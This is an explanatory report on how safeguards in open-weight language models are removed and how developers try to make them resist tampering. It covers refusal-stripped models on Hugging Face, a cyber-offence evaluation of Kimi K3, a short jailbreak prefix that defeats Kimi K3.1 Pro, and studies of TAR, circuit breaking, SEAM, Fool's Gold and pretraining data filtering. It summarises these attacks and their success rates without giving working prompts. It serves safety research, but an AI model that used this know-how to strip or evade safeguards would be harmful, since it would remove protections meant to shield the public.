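Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July Hugging Face, the main public library for open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

The count shows that removal has become a routine hobby, but it is only a count of labels. One original model can account for many entries because people upload it in several sizes and formats, and some uploaders may exaggerate what they have removed. The count also misses altered models that owners keep private or share elsewhere, and it doesn't measure how many people use the models or what for.

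Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model altered to answer anything isn't necessarily designed for any of those things. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Similar models stayed up, and the company didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it had treated them differently.

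People who make these models regard refusals as censorship, and point out that a model that answers everything need not serve a bad purpose. They have a point about some users, such as security testers and novelists, who may run into refusals constantly without having any harmful aim. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks offering the resulting models to everyone is different. Arditi, whose research helped make removal easy, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

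Taking down the most blatant examples probably does some good, because it makes a casual search less rewarding.

### When the habit never covered the task

An unaltered model can also help with an attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks before Moonshot had released the weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from attacking a simulated network.

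The network exercise had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A real company would be harder to break into, because the test network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. K3 was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run its own code on the target, which was the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

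K3 was therefore well behind the leading models in skill, but refusals did not hold it back. In Agarwal's audit, by contrast, K3 refused most harmful prompts. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different kinds of task. A blunt request for something harmful resembles the examples that developers use in refusal training. A long technical job, in which the model runs commands and reads the results, looks much like the legitimate security work that developers want their models to do. A model refuses only what its training taught it to recognise, and attack is especially hard to distinguish from defence in cybersecurity.

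The comparison with US models does not show whose refusals are better, because the two institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability.

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This is Moonshot's own description, but the choice makes sense for a developer that plans to publish the model's weights. A deployer can't recover a missing skill by removing refusals, though it may be able to teach the skill again.

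Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals did little against people trying to get around them. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they used the same short piece of text with every request, it complied with up to 99.4%, without any retraining.

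### What refusals still do

The 0.3% deserves as much attention as the 99.4%. Someone who asks K3.1 Pro a dangerous question out of anger or curiosity will almost always get a refusal. Many will then give up, and a teenager asking about self-harm is unlikely to go looking for an altered model. Filters can also stop these requests, but only where a deployer runs them, whereas refusals are present by default on any service or laptop that runs the original weights.

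Trained refusals are also much harder to remove when the deployer has no access to the weights. The techniques that defeated GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models in tests by Fasano and colleagues. Other protections around Claude may have contributed, so the result does not measure refusal training alone. But two of the three techniques were unavailable to a customer of Anthropic's service, because one requires the weights and the other requires more control over the model's input than the service allows.

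Refusal training may matter most when a deployer holds a working copy of a model under a contract that forbids retraining. Such a deployer can rewrite the system prompt and may be free to leave out the classifier, so the model's own refusals become the main technical obstacle left. They are a weak obstacle to a clever prompt, but the model will still often refuse when staff ask for something the developer ruled out, and someone would then have to deliberately work around the refusal.

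Training a model to refuse more reliably does little to stop a deployer who downloads the weights and wants the refusals gone, because the same few methods still remove them. Some developers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, and others have tried to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge to share once it stops refusing.

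## Training a model to resist tampering, and how well it holds

Ordinary refusal training only teaches a model how to respond to prompts and leaves its knowledge in place, so a deployer with the weights can undo the refusals with a little more training. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which they must do before the model is released.

Some of these methods protect a model's refusals. Others first train a finished model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject, which is called unlearning, and then try to keep a deployer from restoring that knowledge.

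### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method in which the developer attacks its own model during training. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, makes a temporary copy, and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights after a batch of examples. The developer then checks how much of the safeguard is left in the copy and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, the researchers repeated this cycle 750 times, using different data in the simulated attacks.

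In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

*λ₁ · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)*

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and T is low if the safeguard still works in the attacked copy. E is the average over the simulated attacks. R is low if the original still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to their earlier values. The two λs set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

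Minimising this sum exactly would require tracing how every step of the attack depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR approximates this by computing the change that would repair the attacked copy and applying it directly to the original.

The choice of T mattered a great deal. An earlier approach was to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next words, which amounts to guessing. This eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

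The main tests used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Without protection it scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. With TAR it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. A model protected by an earlier unlearning method rose from 31.2% back to 64.9%.

The worst case is a better measure of safety than the average, because a deployer with its own copy of the model can try many attacks and keep the best result. Six of the 26 attacks brought the TAR model's score above 50%, and one brought it to 68%, almost as high as without TAR. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

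TAR did less for refusals, where the gain was small and the model became much worse at conversation. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### Changing the activations behind harmful answers

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in 2024. It doesn't teach the model to write a refusal. It disrupts the activations that the model would use to compose a harmful answer, so that the answer falls apart partway through. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self and minimises

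*c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + c₂ · ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖*

where x is harmful text, y is harmless text, h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ gives those of the frozen copy. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The c₁ term therefore pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the c₂ term keeps its activations on harmless text where they were.

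Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking mainly as a defence against jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks by roughly 90%, with almost no loss of general ability. It did not protect well against fine-tuning. After Tamirisa and colleagues put a circuit-broken model through five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than against the model with ordinary refusal training.

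Latent adversarial training, from Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024, also works on activations. A jailbreak changes a model's activations by way of the words in the prompt. Latent adversarial training skips the words. In each round, a search finds the small change to the activations that does the most to make the model misbehave, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

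*min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x, δ) ]*

Here δ is the change to the activations, ε limits its size, and L is high when the model responds badly to the prompt x. The inner search looks for the δ that maximizes L, and the outer training adjusts the model to minimize that worst-case L.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues later aimed the search at particular harmful behaviours. They reported that this made models more resistant to jailbreaks than a strong earlier method did, with orders of magnitude less computation, and made unlearned knowledge harder to recover. Researchers hope it also helps against tampering, because changed weights cause harm by changing activations, so a model that tolerates changed activations may tolerate some changes to its weights. But training covers only activation changes within the limit ε, and a deployer's fine-tuning can cause larger ones.

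### Making the model break

A self-destructing model is one that hostile fine-tuning ruins. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 and trained a small language model to be a poor starting point for learning a harmful task but a good one for harmless tasks. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a version for chatbots in which learning a harmful task damages the model's other abilities.

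The trap depends on gradients. The gradient of a model's error is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the error fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient on harmful examples *a* and the gradient on harmless examples *b*. If an attacker takes one step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on harmless text changes by approximately

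*−η · (a · b)*

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a · b is positive, and the attacker's step doesn't harm the model's general ability. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposite directions, so that a · b is negative and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The full objective is

*U(θ) + α · P(θ) + β · cos(a, b)*

The cosine term is designed to make the model's general ability collapse under attack. The P term rewards refusals and keeps the model stable. The U term rewards the model for being bad at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer hurt the model's general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

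On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, SEAM lowered the average score on general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks. Weak attacks left the model working but mostly harmless. The strongest attack pushed its general score below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the harmfulness score above 10% and left the general score above 30%, and none of the attacks in their main tests did both.

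Another test mixed harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, which is closer to what a careless deployer might do. With 20% harmful examples, the harmfulness score rose to 76.6% for the undefended model and to 9.5% for the SEAM model, which lost no general ability.

An attacker can respond by trying to preserve the model's abilities while teaching it to be harmful. Wang and colleagues tested some attacks of this kind but left more specialised ones to future research. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews later work and reports that such attacks have since broken both SEAM and TAR.

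Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent, because a deployer that ruins one copy of the model can start again from the original file. It works only if nearly every attempt the deployer has the resources to make would trigger it.

### Letting the refusals go

Fool's Gold assumes that the deployer will succeed in removing refusals, and changes what the model says afterwards. Without its refusals, the model answers dangerous questions fluently but gets something critical wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, with no sign of the error. Acting on such an answer takes time and money, so Russinovich argues that a source that is often wrong is of little use to an attacker even if it is sometimes right.

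To train this behaviour, the developer simulates the removal of refusals and minimises

*D(removed(θ)) + F(θ) + 2 · K(θ)*

D measures how badly the model reproduces prepared false answers while the simulation suppresses its refusals. With the model in its normal state, F measures how badly it reproduces its original refusals, and K measures how far its responses to harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's. In a later stage, the developer removes the refusals from the current version of the model, samples 16 answers to each question and has another model judge them. Direct preference optimisation then makes the fatally flawed answers more likely and the usable ones less likely.

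Russinovich tested the mechanism with a harmless phrase. A model trained to use the phrase under simulated removal used it in 0.55% of responses before real removal and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of responses before removal and 0.14% after. So a developer can give a model a behaviour that rarely appears until somebody tampers with the model.

Russinovich then defended eight models from five families, and seven met the criteria set in advance. Once the models' refusals were gone, GPT-4.1 judged that between 51% and 90% of their answers to new dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. The gain was smallest for gpt-oss-20b, partly because 45% of the undefended version's answers were already fatally flawed.

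A persistent deployer can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 questions on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. In one test on Qwen3-14B, further training with information from another model also weakened the defence, cutting the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The defence doesn't stop a jailbreak that doesn't change the weights, and a deployer can avoid it entirely if the developer has ever published an undefended version of the same model.

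Novelists and security testers who download an altered model would also get confident falsehoods without knowing it. A false answer about chemicals can itself be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich accepts that nobody has yet shown how to write false answers that are reliably safe, and treats this as a problem to solve before deployment.

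### How to measure resistance

The simplest measure is the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands before it fails. This number is easy to inflate because steps vary in size. A setting called the learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many training steps protected versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed to return to above 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the lowest of five learning rates, a TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% within 66 to 126 steps on average. A developer who tested only the lowest rate could truthfully report that the model withstood more than 500 steps.

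A second approach is to limit how much usefulness the attacker may sacrifice and then look for the most harmful model it can get. TamperBench, the benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 and accepts only attacks that lower the model's score on a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%, so a model that starts at 45% has to keep at least 40.5%. When the researchers maximised harmfulness without this limit, one attack cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

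A Fool's Gold model complies with nearly every request once its refusals are removed, so a test that measures only compliance would show the defence failing completely even when most of the answers are useless.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that testers should also look at what happens during an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. At each step *t*, TamperTest multiplies safety by capability. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up the product over the whole attack:

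*TRI = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T*

Every 100 steps, the researchers measure both quantities, and they use these measurements to estimate the area under the curve. Their published scores are all below 1, which suggests that they divide the area by the number of steps.

Two hypothetical models each go through 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and both fall from a safety of 0.7 to 0.3. Model A falls between steps 400 and 500, and model B falls between steps 0 and 100. The product of safety and capability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 before the fall and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 after it, and it averages 0.30 during the fall.

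| | Before the fall | During the fall | After the fall | Total | Total ÷ 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 × 0.42 = 168 | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | none | 198 | 0.396 |
| Model B | none | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 400 × 0.18 = 72 | 102 | 0.204 |

Testing only at the start and the end would give the two models equal scores. Multiplying safety by capability keeps a useless model from scoring high for being harmless. A third model that was broken from the start and guessed at every four-option question would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, so it would score only about 0.19.

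The integral can also give a high safety score to a model that never knew much biology, even if it doesn't resist tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models, and the top two were small models with no special defence, Phi-3 Mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334). They suggest that Phi-3's training data may explain its result. The score is therefore most informative for comparing versions of the same model.

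### What happened when outsiders tested the defences

TamperBench is the broadest independent test so far. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 within the 10% limit. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

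Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, and the researchers used weights published by each defence's inventors. Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which trains a model while simulating the removal of its refusals, brought no clear improvement. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made almost no difference against hostile tampering, where worst-case harmfulness was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

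TAR did best, with a worst case about 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that gap, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

Published weights might not show a defence at its best, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two of the seven severely damaged the Llama models and still left them harmful after attack. Four others, including a self-degrading defence, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

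Using a larger model did not help either. In smaller preliminary tests, hostile fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

The other independent tests support the same conclusion. In the table below, the column for Rosati and colleagues leaves out the lowest learning rate. The undefended model in the TamperTest column is Llama 3.1, a slightly newer version than the one used for the defended models.

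| Defence | Rosati and colleagues: steps to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio | Hossain and colleagues: worst-case harmfulness | Dahlgren and Muhamed: tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10–30 | 0.88 | 0.316 |
| Circuit breaking | 23–33 | No clear improvement | 0.297 |
| Latent adversarial training | Not listed | No clear improvement | 0.321 |
| TAR | 66–126 | About 0.76 | 0.145 |

The advantage of latent adversarial training over no defence in the last column is too small to mean much, since each test had only 100 questions. TAR's low score comes from its capability, which averaged 0.144 over the attack. Its safety averaged 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Guessing would get 25%, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer at all. (The paper's text gives TAR's integral as 0.161, which would still be the lowest score.)

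Rosati and colleagues had some reason to look for failures, because they were testing rivals to their own method. But their results are consistent with those of researchers who had no competing defence. TAR appears to slow an attacker down, but not by much, and it makes the model considerably less useful.

#### Claims that did not last

Some of the early optimism came from tests that were too weak. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and another defence. Some of the claimed protection disappeared when they repeated the original attacks with a different random seed or small changes to the settings, and they warned against relying on such methods in their current state. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that an attack on TAR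 could succeed from some random starting points and fail from others. This inconsistency offers little protection, because a deployer whose attack fails can run it again.

Zora Che and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The methods made the knowledge they targeted hard to reach with a prompt, but most of it was evidently still in the weights.

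Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps, but the best result in outside tests is several hundred. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because researchers test a defence against the attacks they thought of while building it, and an outsider needs to find only one they missed.

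Thousands of steps can cost as little as tens of dollars, so several hundred are hardly an obstacle to a company that can afford to run the model.

Fine-tuning may not be the most worrying attack. In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against attacks that need fewer resources and no training.

#### Where partial resistance might help

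Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the training data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Full-strength attacks still defeated all the tuned defences.

An adversarial deployer with the weights has no reason to stop at 64 fine-tuning steps. But a start-up might never do anything worse than fine-tune on customer-service chats that contain a few bad examples, and a developer that runs a fine-tuning service can cap the number of steps and screen out most of the harmful data. The evidence that tamper resistance helps in these two cases is thin, but it is better than the evidence that any current method stops someone who is deliberately trying to remove the safeguards.

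### Impossible, or only unmet?

The dispute is over whether a developer can make removing a safeguard take enough effort to matter while keeping the model useful. Nobody expects a safeguard to hold against unlimited effort, and Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could train a dangerous model from scratch.

Part of the case for pessimism is mathematical. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues studied defences that slow down an attacker's training. Their own method changes the weights so that the model gives the same answers as before, but its error changes sharply with small further changes to the weights. An attacker then has to train in tiny steps, because larger ones overshoot and wreck the model. At high enough strength, the method stopped every ordinary fine-tuning attack they tried, including attacks on a model with 20 billion parameters, and barely reduced general ability.

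They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. If the defence raises the steepness of the weights to *M*, an attacker who makes the model *k* times as large can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M*. If *M* is 10,000, doubling the model reduces it to 100, and quadrupling the model reduces it to 10. Even if the defender raises *M* enormously, the model size the attacker needs grows only slowly. Under the paper's assumptions, the proof covers any defence that works by increasing this steepness.

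A second result concerns unlearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the right answers, but which still learns them in a single training step. What a model knows is separate from how quickly it can learn, so showing that knowledge has been removed doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. A guarantee would also have to limit how fast an attacker's training can work.

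A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that a bad actor may have an AI model to help with the engineering needed to get past a safeguard. If a capable coding model can supply the skill that a deployer lacks, the only remaining barrier is the cost of computation, and resistance designed around today's attackers will be less effective against next year's.

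The optimists can reply that none of this rules out a useful defence. The proof about steepness applies to one family of methods, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that future work should look outside it. The result on unlearning shows that one kind of evidence is not enough for a guarantee, but not that every unlearned model is easy to retrain. Tamirisa and colleagues point to TAR as proof that progress is possible on a problem some had considered intractable, and they could patch some of TAR's weaknesses once they knew about them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, treats safeguards inside the model as promising but early and calls for sustained research on them.

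On current evidence, tamper resistance is more accurately described as unmet than as impossible, because the proof covers only some defences. Either answer leads a developer about to publish a capable model to the same decision. No published method has kept a useful model's refusals in place against a broad set of attacks by outsiders. Patches also don't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so a defence has to withstand attacks invented after the model's release.

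## Filtering the pretraining data: a model that never learned

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a refusal or block access to knowledge the model already has, while pretraining data filtering keeps the model from learning it. A deployer who removes a refusal can get the answer only if the model knows it. If the model never learned the subject, the deployer has to supply the facts in the prompt or train the model on the subject, and training requires documents as well as computing power.

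Tse and colleagues call safeguards that act before training "uniquely durable" for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that filtering "shows promise" for making open-weight models resist tampering.

This caution is reasonable, because a real filter misses some documents and a model can work out part of a missing subject from related ones. The model can also learn the missing material later, so the strength of the safeguard depends on how hard that material is to teach.

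### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It tested filtering because, according to EleutherAI's companion post of the same name, suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

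The researchers wanted a model that lacked the biology knowledge in WMDP-Bio but was otherwise normal. Their main training set had about 410 million documents, far too many for anyone to read, so they built a two-stage filter.

The first stage is a keyword list. O'Brien and colleagues started with thousands of papers on risky biology that the WMDP-Bio team had collected, and had a language model extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then asked the model whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own, and dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set.

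A keyword list is fast but imprecise. On a set of labelled documents, this one flagged 98% of those it was meant to find, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject. A harmless article about vaccines could easily contain two of the terms.

The second stage is a classifier that estimates how likely each flagged document is to cover the risky material. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same facts in other kinds of text. A flagged document returned to the training set only if the classifier put the probability of risky material below about 1%.

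They trained models with two main versions of the filter. The "strong" filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific and instructional text. The "weak" filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

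Running both stages of the filter on all the data would add 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed to train one model. The filtering run took 2,880 processor-hours (80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half), compared with roughly 15,600 to train a model. Measured in processor-hours, filtering seems to add closer to a fifth, although some of that time may have gone on the keyword search, which does not need such expensive processors. Developers can reuse the filtered data for later models, so neither figure seems large enough to deter them from filtering.

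O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the others, they used some documents twice to replace those the filters had removed, so every model had the same amount of training.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio needed cleaning before it could measure the filter's effect. Random guessing among the four options should score 25%, but always choosing the longest one scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore do well through test-taking tricks, and removing biology papers from its training data would not prevent this.

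The researchers discarded the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question text, which left 868. They also made a version in which a model gets only the question and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, so it never sees the options side by side.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
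| Cleaned multiple-choice questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Questions without visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were not shown, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On the cleaned multiple-choice questions they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage. The remaining advantage could come from ordinary biology, from documents the filter missed, or from test-taking tricks that still worked after the cleaning.

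Lack of practice with exams does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents, both gained about 2 points and the gap between them remained.

Filtering did little damage to general ability. The strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed them. But these were modest models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, while another open model of similar size scores 67%. So they had less dangerous knowledge to remove than a developer of a competitive model would.

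### Teaching the subject back

To test resistance to tampering, the researchers fine-tuned their models on about 24,500 papers from the WMDP-Bio collection. Some of these papers were the sources of the test questions, so the fine-tuning came close to training on the test itself. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and used about 305 million tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on the unfiltered model after protecting it with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations behind harmful answers. They tested circuit breaking alone and combined with latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better on both versions of the test. In earlier work, safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so they describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant.

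"Resists up to 10,000 steps" is easy to misread because the test also stopped there. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps will recover the lost performance. The filter slows the deployer down, and 10,000 steps is a measure of the delay.

The difference was clearer with harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of risky biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. An adversarial deployer can therefore undo circuit breaking without any documents on the subject, and a careless one can undo it by accident. Filtering avoids both problems because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. This may be the study's most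 useful result for a start-up that fine-tunes on its customer-service chats.

Filtering did worse in one of the tampering tests, in which the researchers left the weights alone and searched for changes to the model's activations that would help it answer many different questions. These changes raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions surprisingly far. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better on those questions, but filtering held up better when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the attack taught the models to pick likely-looking options. This is plausible because choosing the longest answer improves scores on the test.

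The researchers also tried replacing the risky knowledge with falsehoods, but this worked less well than leaving it out. They had a language model rewrite the risky papers with incorrect facts and mixed the false papers into the final stage of training. These slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised scores on other tests, perhaps because they made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

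### What the lesson costs

Suppose the company from the earlier example downloads one of these filtered models and wants the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues, writing in October 2026, priced an H200 at $5 an hour, so the bill would be

*17 hours × 2 processors × $5 = $170*

Maiwald and colleagues interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four of the study's fine-tuning runs, and estimate that a single run would need about 10 processor-hours, or $50. Training the model took the developer about 15,600 hours on H100s, which costs roughly $62,000 at Maiwald and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour for that processor. Even at $170, the company pays less than 0.3% of that to teach the model what the developer left out.

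If the company needed the same number of tokens and the price per token rose in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times as large would cost between $5,000 and $17,000 to retrain. This is only a rough extrapolation, but most companies that could run such a model could afford that much.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand. They argue that the real obstacle is getting good training data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, so they think a deployer might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and get expert help, to assemble something similar.

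The $200,000 is a poor guide to the deployer's costs, though. It paid for test questions as well as documents, and a deployer doesn't need test questions to teach a model. It also covered subjects other than biology. The biology documents are papers from PubMed, a public database of medical and life-science research. The expert work was in choosing them, and the researchers' own filter shows that software can sort documents by subject quite cheaply.

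The argument has a more general problem. A filter can remove only documents that the developer has collected, and developers collect much of their text from the public web. The deployer therefore often has access to most of what the filter removes, but may lack the time or skill to find it.

Later experiments support this. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on public PubMed text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. This took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Some of that quick recovery probably came from learning the style of journal articles, because both models had trained on educational web pages. Predicting PubMed text is also much easier than answering medical exam questions.

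Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in protein language models. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words, and researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and later fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences, most of which are public. In the most expensive case, recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing, excluding the cost of finding and preparing the data.

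The argument is more convincing for real weapons knowledge. WMDP-Bio is deliberately harmless, and many papers cover its topics, but the details that would matter to an attacker may be scattered through the literature, wrong in places, or never written down. A non-expert would struggle to tell good documents from bad ones, and a model trained on the bad ones would repeat their mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

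So the need for data is probably a real obstacle to a malicious person working alone with rented computing power, but much less of one to a team that includes a biologist. Making the most dangerous data harder to get could increase the obstacle, and the protein results give some support for trying this. Removing the data on one family of viruses mostly affected predictions about that family, which suggests that the models could not easily make up for the missing data by using data on related viruses.

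### Anthropic's filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment, run at Anthropic at about the same time as Deep Ignorance. The researchers aimed to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

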